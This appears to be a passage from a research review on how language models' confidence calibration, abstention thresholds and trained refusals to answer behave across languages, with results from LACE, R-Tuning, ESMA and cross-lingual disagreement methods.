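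When the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA 2 was given two solved examples in the target language, chosen for their similarity to each question, its accuracy in Swahili rose from 7% to 45% and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 46% to 28%. In Russian, accuracy also rose, but ECE doubled from 12% to 24%. The method still needs labelled data, because the examples are chosen from a pool of labelled questions in the target language.

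None of these tests required recalling facts, so the same corrections may not work when a model answers from memory.

### Reading confidence before the last layer

Temperature scaling adjusts the scores that leave the model. Zhou and colleagues instead looked for a better score inside it. At each layer $\ell$, they took the hidden state $h_\ell$ and applied the matrix $W$ that the model normally uses only at the end to turn a hidden state into token scores:

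$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W h_\ell), \qquad c_\ell = p_\ell[\hat{y}]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's final answer, so $c_\ell$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ assigns to it. Only the confidence changes, not the answer.

In English, LLaMA3's calibration improved with depth and was best at the last of its 32 layers. In most other languages, it was best a few layers earlier and then got worse. Using layer 29 instead of the last layer lowered ECE by more than 13 points in German and 16 in Hindi, but raised it slightly in English. Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on mostly English data biases the last layers towards English output. They found a similar pattern in all the model families they examined. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the fine-tuning.

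Their method, LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble), works as follows:

1. Compute the ECE of every layer on labelled questions in language $k$.
2. Keep the set of layers that are better calibrated than the last layer $L$, $\mathcal{G}^{(k)} = \{\ell : \text{ECE}_\ell^{(k)} < \text{ECE}_L^{(k)}\}$.
3. For each new question in that language, average the probabilities from those layers.
4. Optionally, rescale the result with a temperature fitted for that language.

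The table compares LACE with simpler versions that choose layers for all languages together.

| MMMLU | LLaMA3: ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Aya: ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% | 0.230 | 0.64 | 24.4% | 0.305 | 0.68 |
| Last layer, shared temperature | 23.4% | 0.226 | 0.64 | 15.4% | 0.238 | 0.68 |
| Best single layer | 14.3% | 0.228 | 0.71 | 17.6% | 0.271 | 0.67 |
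| Shared set of layers | 11.8% | 0.202 | 0.74 | 13.1% | 0.238 | 0.69 |
| LACE | 6.0% | 0.205 | 0.73 | 11.4% | 0.227 | 0.68 |
| LACE, temperature per language | 4.3% | 0.197 | 0.73 | 4.9% | 0.219 | 0.68 |

For LLaMA3, earlier layers also ranked answers better, which temperature scaling cannot do when there are only two choices. The gain was larger for the compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where LACE raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.79 and lowered ECE from 23.5% to 6.1%, or to 4.9% with temperature scaling. For Aya, the ranking hardly changed, and a shared temperature alone produced most of the improvement in the Brier score.

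The last row has an advantage over the second because it uses a separate temperature for each language. The published comparison doesn't include the last layer with a temperature per language, so it is unclear how much of the final improvement comes from the layers.

LACE trains no weights, but as described it can't be applied to a language with no labelled questions. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 labelled questions per language to choose the layers. Of the layers chosen with either 1,000 or 500 questions, an average of 88% were chosen with both. With 100 questions instead of 500, the overlap fell to 51%.

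The shared set of layers looks more promising for a language without labelled data. For LLaMA3, it had a slightly better Brier score and AUROC than LACE, so choosing layers separately for each language mainly improved ECE. The layers selected for related languages were also similar in the 70-billion-parameter model. Spanish and Portuguese, for example, shared eight of their nine layers. When the researchers deliberately used the wrong language's layers for 20% of the questions, LLaMA3's ECE rose by only 0.3 points. But they chose the shared set using labels from the same languages they tested, so nobody yet knows how well it works in a language left out of the selection. Kyriakou and colleagues did test their alternative, a French-trained probe, without target-language labels.

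The gains were also smaller on open factual questions. On MKQA, LACE lowered LLaMA3's average ECE outside English from 25.7% to 21.1%, but raised it in English from 15.5% to 18.2%. On school mathematics problems, it roughly halved ECE outside English, from 38.4% to 19.3%.

### Reusing an English threshold

A system that abstains below a fixed confidence threshold can fail in two ways when used in another language. It gives more wrong answers if accuracy falls but confidence doesn't, and it withholds correct answers if confidence falls too far.

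Du and colleagues found mostly the first problem. For each decision model, they chose the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct. This threshold accepted 85% of the English answers and 80% of the Tamil ones. Only 90% of the accepted Tamil answers were correct, so the error rate doubled. The share of accepted answers that were correct was 90.6% in Swahili and averaged 92.6% across the 13 languages.

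To restore 95% accuracy on accepted answers in Tamil, the models needed a higher threshold and could accept only 60% of answers, because their confidence was also worse at separating correct Tamil answers from incorrect ones. Choosing the new threshold requires a small number of labelled questions. With 50 per language, accuracy on accepted answers averaged 93.7%, and with 200 it reached 94.7%.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, found that the problem was mostly correct answers being rejected, not wrong ones being accepted. They sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial services that return a probability for each possible intent. At a 90% threshold, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna accepted 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Of the accepted answers, 5.1% were wrong in English and at most 8.1%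 in any other language. But 32% of all Swahili requests were classified correctly and still rejected, compared with 22% of English requests.

The same threshold failed in the other way on XNLI, where up to 29% of accepted answers were wrong in Urdu. The problem a reused threshold causes can therefore depend on the task, even for one model. The problem on the voice requests didn't show up in ECE, since gpt-6-luna's ECE in the other languages didn't differ detectably from its ECE in English. Coverage is easy to check without labels, by counting how many answers pass the threshold, but measuring the error rate among those answers requires labels.

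Translating each request into English before classifying it needs no labels either, and it nearly removed the difference in coverage. Among requests that a service classified correctly in both languages, it accepted the English version 8.6 to 11.7 points more often on average before translation, and 0.8 to 1.4 points more often after. Yao and colleagues also tested requests that native speakers wrote in five African languages. Machine translation raised the accuracy of Microsoft's service on these from 70% to 92%, and its coverage from 43% to 81%. English still had higher coverage when every language had its own threshold aimed at 5% errors. These results may also not carry over to factual questions, because recalling a fact is much harder than recognising a request to play music, and translation can garble the names that factual questions depend on.

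Alfarano and colleagues found that reasoning in English makes the quality of uncertainty estimates more even across languages, but a single threshold may still not suit every language. If all of a model's Swahili scores are 20 points lower than its English ones, a threshold of 70% in English corresponds to 50% in Swahili, even if the scores rank answers well in both languages.

Some systems pass doubtful questions to a larger model instead of abstaining. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues simulated this in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (October 2026), using small and large versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They pooled multiple-choice questions in English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu and sent the half with the smallest gap between the top two options to the larger model. This amounts to using one threshold for all four languages, though not one fitted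 in English.

The share of questions the system passed to the larger model varied by language. Across nine combinations of test and model family, the gap between the highest and lowest shares ranged from 3 to 30 percentage points. English had the lowest share in five combinations and Bengali in three. On average, the system passed on 44% of English questions and 51% to 53% of those in the other languages. Passing on more Hindi than English questions is reasonable if the small model makes more mistakes in Hindi.

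Hossen and colleagues then passed on the least confident half of the questions in each language, which requires knowing each question's language but not its correct answer. Overall accuracy hardly changed. English gained 1.4 points, and the other three languages lost between 0.3 and 0.6.

Neither rule worked well on the test of knowledge and reasoning, where low confidence was no better than chance at finding the mistakes that the larger model would correct. The small Llama model was wrong on 85% of all its answers, and on 86% of the fifth it was most confident about. With confidence scores like these, a separate threshold for each language would do little to keep wrong answers from users.

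## Does English training in admitting ignorance carry over?

A confidence threshold withholds a model's doubtful answers. Developers can also train the model itself to say that it doesn't know. If they did this in English and the behavior carried over to other languages, Swahili speakers would benefit without anyone writing Swahili training data. Almost nobody has tested this directly. In the best test so far, on two small models, less than a third of the English improvement appeared in other languages.

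### How models learn to decline

Refusal-aware fine-tuning starts by testing what a model knows. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the reference answers. They then trained it to add "I am sure" after the answers to questions it had got right, and "I am unsure" after the rest. In another version, they replaced those unsure answers with an expression of uncertainty, so the model learned to decline. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary instruction tuning teaches a model to guess because it supplies an answer to every question, including those the model can't answer from memory.

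The labels show which questions one model can answer, not how hard the questions are. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) uses the same division to judge whether training succeeded, since the trained model should still answer the questions the original model got right and decline those the original got wrong.

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies instead of showing it what to write. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing never scores lower than declining to answer, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out. The leading models it tested typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong, even when declining would have scored better.

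A penalty for wrong answers changes this, as in the scoring rule that Wei and colleagues suggest for SimpleQA. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only if the model's chance $q$ of being right is above $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

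Models don't necessarily learn to apply this rule question by question. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics with different penalties for wrong answers. The model initially got 70% of its answers right, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of about 2.3. Below that penalty, it kept answering, even on most of the problems where its chance of success was too low to justify answering. At four times that penalty, it declined even problems it had always solved. Gentler incentives may work better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

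Wu and colleagues also had trouble with the direct rule. They told Qwen3-4B a different $t$ each time, but its refusal rate hardly changed. Training it to state a confidence $p$ worked better. The reward was $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is $2pq - p^2$, which is highest when $p = q$. The training used only mathematics, yet on SimpleQA the model's calibration error was close to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it was far less accurate than they were, and a model can be well calibrated on hard questions by stating low confidence in every answer.

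Some of what a model learns about its own uncertainty carries over from one task to another, at least in English, but the results are uneven. In one R-Tuning test on unfamiliar subject areas, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA ranked its answers much better after R-Tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning (an average precision of 77% against 64%), but the 7-billion version did slightly worse (75% against 78%).

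### Known in English, unknown in Swahili

Changing the language, unlike changing the task, alters what a model can recall. For example, Llama 3.3 70B could recall the capital of Irion County in English but not in Hindi. The table divides 1,000 invented questions by whether a model can answer them in English and in Swahili.

| | Known in Swahili | Unknown in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Known in English | 350 | 300 |
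| Unknown in English | 50 | 300 |

If training in English works perfectly, the model answers the 650 questions it knows in English and declines the other 350. Its behaviour in Swahili then depends on what it has learned. It may have learned which kinds of question it can answer, for instance that it is good on American geography and poor on medieval battles. It may instead have learned to base its reply on an internal signal of whether it can recall the answer. Or it may have learned only to write "I don't know" after English questions.

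| What the model learned in English | Right in Swahili | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which questions it can answer in English | 350 | 300 | 350 |
| To follow a signal that also works in Swahili | 400 | 0 | 600 |
| To decline only in English | 400 | 600 | 0 |

In the top row, every wrong answer is to a question the model knows only in English. The model also declines to answer the 50 questions it knows only in Swahili.

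The overall non-hallucination rate wouldn't show which of these had happened. It is 54% in the top row (350 of 650), but a model with a weak internal signal could have the same rate. A better test compares two groups of questions that the model can't answer in Swahili: those it knows in English and those it knows in neither language. A model that has learned which English questions it can answer will guess at the first group and decline the second. A model that follows an internal signal should decline similar shares of both, though facts it knows in neither language may be more obscure and so easier to recognise as unknown. The 50 questions the model knows only in Swahili provide another check, because only a model with a working signal will answer them.

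To run this test, researchers would need to measure which questions the model can answer correctly in each language before they train it to abstain. They would need to ask each question several times so that lucky guesses don't count as knowledge.

The same mismatch makes it risky to translate an English refusal-training set into Swahili along with its labels. In the example, 350 of the 1,000 labels would be wrong. Most of the wrong labels would train the model to answer questions when it doesn't know the answer in Swahili, which is what the training is meant to stop. The labels should come from the model's own Swahili answers.

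That doesn't necessarily require a Swahili answer key. A variant of R-Tuning samples ten answers to each question and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. It generally ranked answers better than the version that checks them against references. In Swahili, however, it would depend on recognising when two differently worded answers mean the same thing, which is also the weak point of semantic entropy.

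Training with rewards has a similar problem. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, a model that answers all 1,000 questions scores 300 in English (650 right, 350 wrong) but -200 in Swahili (400 right, 600 wrong). If training in English mainly teaches the model that answering scores better than abstaining, as *Honesty Is a Race* found with low penalties, that lesson will be wrong in Swahili.

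### Tests in Spanish, Chinese and Korean

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, came closest to a direct test. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on English trivia, then tested them in three other languages without further training. In separate prompts, each model answered a question and said whether it knew the answer. It earned 2 points for a right answer it claimed to know, 0 for a wrong answer it claimed to know, and 1 whenever it said it did not know.

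Their training method, ESMA, creates many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored best. They measured discrimination as

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of its right answers that the model claims to know, $F$ is the same share for its wrong answers, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A value of 0 means that the claims carry no information, and 1 is moderately good.

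The table also shows how often the model admitted not knowing when its answer was wrong, which is $1-F$. This follows from $d'$, the accuracy $a$ and the share of questions $A$ on which the model's claim matched the result, because

$$A = aH + (1-a)(1-F)$$

The English row uses Natural Questions, the set from which the questions in the other languages come.

| Before → after English training | 1.5B: $d'$ | 1.5B: admits not knowing when wrong | 3B: $d'$ | 3B: admits not knowing when wrong |
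|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.19 → 0.79 | 55% → 80% | 0.34 → 0.84 | 92% → 59% |
| Spanish | 0.49 → 0.63 | 16% → 35% | 0.44 → 0.72 | 37% → 37% |
| Chinese | 0.08 → 0.29 | 7% → 3% | 0.50 → 0.56 | 25% → 32% |
| Korean | 0.27 → 0.42 | 75% → 64% | 0.26 → 0.38 | 97% → 92% |

Discrimination improved in all six tests outside English, but by an average of 0.16, compared with 0.55 in English. The models got only 2% to 11% of the questions right in these languages, so $H$ is based on few answers and the individual gains are uncertain.

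Willingness to admit ignorance carried over much less reliably. After training, the smaller model claimed to know the answers to 97% of the Chinese questions it got wrong, slightly more than before. Its claims had become a little more informative, but it would have warned a Chinese speaker even less often. In English, the share of wrongly answered questions on which the larger model admitted ignorance fell from 92% to 59%. This is less bad than it looks, because before training the model also denied knowing 86% of the answers it got right.

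Park and colleagues tried two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, with the same English data. PPO did not improve discrimination in any of the six tests outside English. GRPO improved it in four, and in Korean the larger model did better with GRPO than with ESMA. But GRPO's average gain was only 0.08 outside English, compared with 0.40 in English.

One of their English experiments supports the idea that a model can learn to use an internal signal. They taught the smaller model facts about invented events, then applied ESMA using only real trivia. The model's discrimination on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Learning which trivia topics it answered well would hardly have helped with invented events, although it may have recognised questions it had already seen.

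They also found that R-Tuning, which trains a model to judge an answer it has just given, can succeed at that task without improving the model's predictions of whether it can answer. Average precision rose from 15% to 93%, but $d'$ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, so the model's claims to know an answer became slightly misleading. If the skill transfers this poorly between two English prompts, a change of language could easily disrupt it too.

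The multilingual tests asked models whether they knew an answer but didn't test whether they would decline to answer when allowed to. In English, the larger model's "I don't know" replies matched its knowledge on 78% of questions after ESMA, up from 60%, even though the training never used the prompt that allowed such replies. Nobody has repeated this test in the other languages. The study also didn't include a low-resource language or a model trained in Korean or Chinese for comparison, so it can't show how much of the missing gain comes from weak language skills.

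### Ordinary instruction tuning can spread overconfidence

Training in one language can also have bad effects in others. The earlier Yoruba results of Huang and colleagues showed that instruction tuning on high-resource languages can raise confidence in a low-resource one without raising accuracy. The researchers describe the accuracy gains across their two exams, in 29 and 42 languages, as marginal or non-existent.

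On the 29-language exam, however, average accuracy rose by 4 to 12 points across the three models, and Mistral's ECE fell slightly. These averages include high-resource languages, so the other languages may not have improved.

Their remedy was label smoothing. Normal training pushes the probability of the correct next token towards 1. Label smoothing aims for a less extreme target. If the vocabulary has $K$ tokens, the target for token $k$ is

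$$y_k = (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}\{k = \text{correct}\} + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the correct token's target probability is just over 0.9, and the training loss rises if the model assigns it a higher probability than that. Huang and colleagues applied label smoothing only to the instruction data and added no text in low-resource languages.

| 42-language exam: ECE (accuracy) | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning with smoothing |
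|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, OpenHermes | 5.1% (32.6%) | 31.7% (37.2%) | 4.4% (37.0%) |
| Mistral 7B, Tulu 3 | 4.1% (35.4%) | 6.6% (39.1%) | 4.6% (39.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | 2.3% (43.1%) | 7.3% (44.0%) | 3.8% (44.1%) |

Smoothing removed most or all of the added error with almost no loss of accuracy. It helped Llama less on the 29-language exam, lowering ECE from 16.3% to 14.8% after tuning on Tulu 3.

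A small change to training in high-resource languages can therefore improve calibration in languages without training data. But smoothing discourages high confidence in both right and wrong answers. The study doesn't report AUROC, so its results don't show whether confidence became better at identifying wrong answers. Smoothing also doesn't train a model to abstain.

### Training on translated questions

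Xiao and colleagues tried to bring languages closer together inside Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models by fine-tuning them to translate questions, for example from Khmer into English. The training pairs contained no answers and no labels for whether a question had an answer.

Afterwards, probes better distinguished questions with false premises from sound ones. In the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy across languages rose by 2.3 points to 88%. In the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B, training on Khmer–Thai or Lao–English pairs raised average accuracy by more than 10 points. The Llama result may be more useful, because probes otherwise transfer poorly in those layers, which are also the closest to the model's output.

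Training on Khmer and English also improved results for Chinese, one of Qwen2.5's strongest languages. Xiao and colleagues suggest that unanswerable questions in a weak language activate a safety mechanism tied to the model's stronger languages. They didn't compare this training with training on answerable questions alone, so general practice in translation could explain the improvement just as well.

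These gains are all in what a probe can detect. The experiments didn't test whether the fine-tuned models declined more questions or corrected more false premises, and earlier results show that models often fail to act on information that a probe can detect.

### Clues from released models

In *SeaLLMs 3*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2024) describe a model for Southeast Asian languages that they built from Qwen2. Its training included examples of refusing questions about things that don't exist. They tested it on equal numbers of answerable questions and unanswerable questions about invented things. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused.

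| F1 for refusals | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Thai | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 64% | 36% | 53% | 46% | 56% |
| SeaLLMs 3 7B | 71% | 77% | 78% | 62% | 68% |

Llama 3 seems to have learned to decline only in English, but the test detected refusals by searching for keywords chosen for each language. If Llama replied to Thai questions in English, the test may have counted its refusals as answers.

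The SeaLLMs scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that refused every question would score 67%. On a smaller set of questions refined by linguists, SeaLLMs scored 82% to 90% in the four languages other than English, which is too high to come from refusing every question. The extra training probably helped, but it also included more text in these languages. Because the training and the test both used invented things, the model may have learned to spot unfamiliar names rather than to notice when it couldn't recall a real fact.

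Refusing harmful requests is a different skill from admitting ignorance. In a separate safety test, 71% of Llama 3's replies to potentially harmful requests in Thai were safe, compared with 88% in English. Training a model to avoid harm in Thai therefore doesn't ensure that it will admit ignorance in Thai. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because replies in the safety test were translated into English before grading, so a refusal written in the wrong language would still be recognized.

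Comparisons of other released models are even weaker evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on a much smaller share of its failures in Arabic than in English, while MiniMax-M3 showed no difference. We can't tell whether English training carried over in one and not the other without knowing how much abstention training each model received in each language.

The Jais 3 models are better suited to testing this because they come with saved versions of each model from every stage of training, and the K2 Horizon models they started from are public too. Asking each version the same questions in English and Arabic would show when the models began to abstain and when the gap between the languages appeared. To find out whether English abstention training caused the change, researchers would still have to train two otherwise identical models, one with that training and one without it.

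## Can disagreement between languages show when to abstain?

Training a model to abstain requires data and access to its weights, but comparing its answers across languages requires neither. If a question has one correct answer and a model gives different answers in two languages, at least one must be wrong. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked for the capital of Irion County in English, German, Hindi and Bengali, its English and German answers matched, but its Hindi and Bengali answers differed from those and from each other. A developer can therefore tell that at least two of the four answers are wrong without knowing the correct one.

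Comparing a model's answers across languages doesn't show which ones are wrong. If the model answers correctly in English and German but incorrectly in Hindi and Bengali, abstaining in all four languages would prevent the false answers but also withhold the correct ones. Agreement doesn't prove an answer right either, because a model can make the same mistake in every language.

### How much agreement is worth

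Suppose a model answers four-option questions in five languages and is right 60% of the time in each. Its errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, so if the English answer is wrong, each other language has a chance of $w = 0.4/3 \approx 0.13$ of giving the same wrong answer. If $j$ of the other four languages agree with the English answer, the odds that it is right are

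$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \cdot \frac{0.6^{\,j}\; 0.4^{\,4-j}}{w^{\,j}\,(1-w)^{4-j}}$$

| Other languages that agree | Share of questions | English answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 21% | 98% |
| 2 | 24% | 87% |
| 1 | 23% | 40% |
| 0 | 24% | 6% |

If the system answers only when at least two other languages agree, it answers 53% of the questions and gets 93% of those right.

Suppose all five answers come from one source, perhaps because the model learned a single misconception or translates every question into English internally. The languages then always agree, so the system never abstains and is still right only 60% of the time.

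Even occasional sharing makes unanimity a weaker sign that an answer is right. If the five answers come from one source on a tenth of the questions, and are still right 60% of the time on those questions, unanimous answers are right only 76% of the time, which is less often than answers given in exactly four of the five languages.

Real models fall between these extremes. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) found that a model's correct answers were more consistent across versions of a question than its wrong ones, so agreement is some evidence that an answer is right. But many errors are shared across languages. On Polish medical exams and their English translations, *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer* (2024) found that when models answered a question wrongly in both languages, they picked the same wrong option more often than not. If errors were independent and spread evenly over four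 wrong options, the two answers would match only a quarter of the time.

*FirmCORe* (2026) tested reasoning about business partnerships in two languages. Qwen3.6-27B gave the same wrong answer in both languages for 21.5% of question pairs, and Gemma 3 12B did so for 38.8%. Gemma gave different wrong answers for another 43.3%, so comparing its answers across languages would have missed almost half of the cases in which it was wrong in both. The share could differ for factual recall, which *FirmCORe* did not test.

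### Criticising an answer in several languages

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) used several languages to review an answer rather than to produce it. They first tested seven existing abstention methods on Aya-13B, an open-weight multilingual model, and scored each by abstain accuracy, the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or declines when it would have been wrong.

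The methods scored up to 20.5 percentage points lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The largest drop, from 61.5% to 41.0%, was for a prompt that asks for additional information. When asked to state its confidence in low-resource languages, Aya gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

Their own method has three steps:

1. The model proposes an answer.
2. It writes three paragraphs of feedback on whether the answer is correct, each in a chosen language.
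3. It reads the feedback and judges the answer true or false. If it judges the answer false, it abstains.

Feng and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the feedback languages: the question's own language three times, English three times, three random languages, and three related languages. They measured relatedness by averaging six attributes, including syntax, geography and ancestry. This gave Hindi, Telugu and Nepali for Bengali, but Arabic, Slovak and Danish for Chinese, so the measure did not always work as intended.

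They tested Aya-13B, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on machine-translated exam and common-sense questions (M-MMLU and M-Hellaswag) and on the reading test Belebele. The table shows average abstain accuracy in seven low-resource South Asian languages.

| Languages of the feedback | Aya-13B, exam | Aya-13B, common sense | GPT-4, exam | GPT-4, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question's own language | 55.1% | 50.1% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
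| English | 59.9% | 52.7% | 61.7% | 42.1% |
| Random | 58.3% | 55.1% | 63.1% | 45.7% |
| Related | 63.5% | 57.7% | 67.8% | 59.2% |

Related languages worked best each time. Feng and colleagues report a gain of up to 9.2% over the strongest earlier method. This figure appears to be relative, since it matches GPT-4's rise on exam questions from about 62.1% to 67.8%, or 5.7 points. In that comparison, the earlier method translated the question into English and reused the English decision to abstain.

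Abstain accuracy can make a weak method look strong. With one earlier method, Aya answered almost all the low-resource exam questions and its abstain accuracy was 33.7%, so it must have been right about a third of the time. Declining every question would have scored about 66%, more than the 63.5% for feedback in related languages.

The other published scores imply roughly the following results for Aya with related-language feedback. Out of 100 questions, it answered about 27 and got 12 of them right. It declined about 51 that it would have got wrong and 21 that it would have got right. Its accuracy was 45% on the questions it answered, compared with 34% if it had answered every question, so the feedback helped. But its decisions to abstain had an AUROC of only about 0.57, calculated the same way as for hedges.

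Cultural closeness seemed to matter more than linguistic closeness. On the exam questions, choosing languages from the same cultural group in the World Values Survey raised ChatGPT's score for low-resource languages from 44.3% to 53.2%, while its score for high-resource languages stayed at 64%. The gap between high- and low-resource languages was also largest in subjects such as US and European history.

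A nine-point difference may not be reliable here, however. When Aya received feedback in random languages, its low-resource score was 50% with two pieces of feedback, 58% with three and 50% with four, and there is no obvious reason why three should be so much better.

The content of the feedback supports using disagreement more directly. GPT-4 translated each set of three comments into English and classified how they related to one another. Decisions were most accurate when the comments conflicted, and related languages produced the most conflicts. The low-resource score on exam questions also rose from 67.8% to 71.5% when a second model, Aya, wrote the feedback on GPT-4's answers.

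Feedback can be wrong, so in *CausalAbstain*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tried to use it only when it matters. They ask the model several times whether its answer is right, with and without feedback. They ignore the feedback if it shifts the split between "right" and "wrong" verdicts by less than the split without feedback differs from 50/50.

As described, this test can never change the decision. If most verdicts after feedback contradict the original verdict, they are further from it than a coin toss is, so the rule follows them. If most agree with it, ignoring them makes no difference. The rule therefore amounts to a majority vote over the verdicts after feedback. With GPT-4o, this vote still did slightly better than Feng and colleagues' method, at 73.8% against 72.5% on exam questions and 75.4% against 73.0% on common-sense ones.

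### Comparing translated answers

Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, compares the answers themselves. The method translates a question and its options into six auxiliary languages, asks the model in each, and translates the answers back. It then selects the answer $s$ most similar to the others and measures how closely the remaining $n-1$ answers match it:

$$c = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i \neq s} w_i \,\text{sim}(s, i), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1.5 & \text{if } \text{sim}(s,i) > 0.8 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

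Here $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two answers are in meaning. The system abstains if $c$ is below a threshold, which ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 depending on the model.

Duwal tested five open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 200 exam questions in each of six languages. The auxiliary languages were either all high-resource, all mid-resource or all low-resource. The table compares the best plain accuracy with the method's best score.

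| Language of the question | Best plain accuracy | Best MKA score | Model and auxiliary languages for the MKA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 24.5% | 42.0% | Gemma 2 27B, low-resource |
| English | 62.0% | 71.6% | Gemma 2 27B, high-resource |
| Indonesian | 43.5% | 52.8% | Gemma 2 27B, high-resource |
| Swahili | 28.5% | 34.2% | Aya Expanse 8B, mid-resource |
| Japanese | 51.5% | 45.5% | Gemma 2 27B, high-resource |
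| Yoruba | 39.0% | 29.4% | Aya Expanse 8B, high-resource |

The method did not help in Yoruba. Duwal suggests poor translation as the reason, and the translation system performs much worse in Yoruba than in Swahili. In Japanese, the result depended on the model. Aya Expanse 8B fell from 51.5% to at most 35.8%, while Gemma 2 9B rose from 28.5% to 42.5%.

The two columns measure different things, so the reported 71.2% gain in Bengali is not a gain in correct answers. The MKA score adds the share of questions answered correctly to the share rightly declined, then multiplies the sum by the share answered. Gemma 2 27B had a plain accuracy of 15.5% in Bengali. Declining 39% of the questions at random, with no information about which answers were wrong, would have given it an MKA score of about 26%.

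The plain Bengali scores are also suspicious, because all five models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the scoring missed some right answers. Duwal also chose the thresholds on the same questions used for the results, which favours the method. The improvement in Bengali may be partly real, but these figures can't show how much.

### When disagreement misleads

Translation errors can make a model's answers differ between languages even when it solves each version correctly. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found a mathematics problem in which "every second glass" costs 60% of the full price of $5, but the German translation has "each additional glass". For ten glasses, the right answer is $40 in English and $32 in German, so a system that abstains when answers differ would abstain here.

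Answers can also differ in detail without either being wrong, as with "Texas" and "the United States". *Investigating Information Inconsistency in Multilingual Open-Domain Question Answering* (2022) tested a system that looked up answers in documents and found inconsistent answers for 66 of 146 questions. Only three questions involved facts that really differed between languages. The other causes included translation, faulty extraction of answers and different levels of detail. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) checks each answer against a reference answer in the same language, because a model may be less reliable when comparing answers in different languages. However, a system deciding whether to abstain has no reference answer.

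Facts that a model can recall in only one language are a harder problem, because better translation won't remove the disagreement. When even the best models in Hupkes and Bogoychev's test answered a question correctly in at least one of two languages, they answered it correctly in both less than half the time. The test's strict word-for-word scoring may understate this overlap. Still, a rule that requires both languages to agree would withhold many right answers, especially on locally sourced questions.

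The right answer can even lose the vote. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, asked a model in Portuguese what goes into *gloriao*, a traditional drink, besides burnt sugar, water and spirits. The model answered lemon zest when it worked in English and coffee, the right answer, when it worked in Portuguese. If three other languages repeated the English mistake, four languages in five would agree on lemon zest.

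One remedy is to give more weight to the language in which the model is more confident. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) samples several answers in English and in the local language, then favours the language whose answers agree more with one another. It uses the result to train models on cultural knowledge, not to decide when to abstain. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B's answer probabilities were more spread out when it was wrong (entropy 0.98) than when it was right (0.41). Pooling languages, with more weight on those in which the model was more confident, gave 77.0% accuracy, higher than in any single language. Such weighting could backfire if the model is more overconfident in one language than in another.

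Some questions have different accepted answers in different communities. The number to call for an ambulance is 112 in Germany and 119 in Japan, so a model that answers 112 in German and 119 in Japanese is helpful rather than inconsistent. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot gave different answers to the same questions in English and Japanese, which need not be a contradiction if each answer follows its own language's norms of meaning. For such questions, a model should state which country or convention its answer applies to instead of abstaining.

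### Several languages or several samples?

Comparing languages takes a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues' method uses five model calls per question, and MKA uses six answers plus translations in both directions. The same computation could be used to sample repeatedly in one language, so a fair test should use the same number of answers for both approaches.

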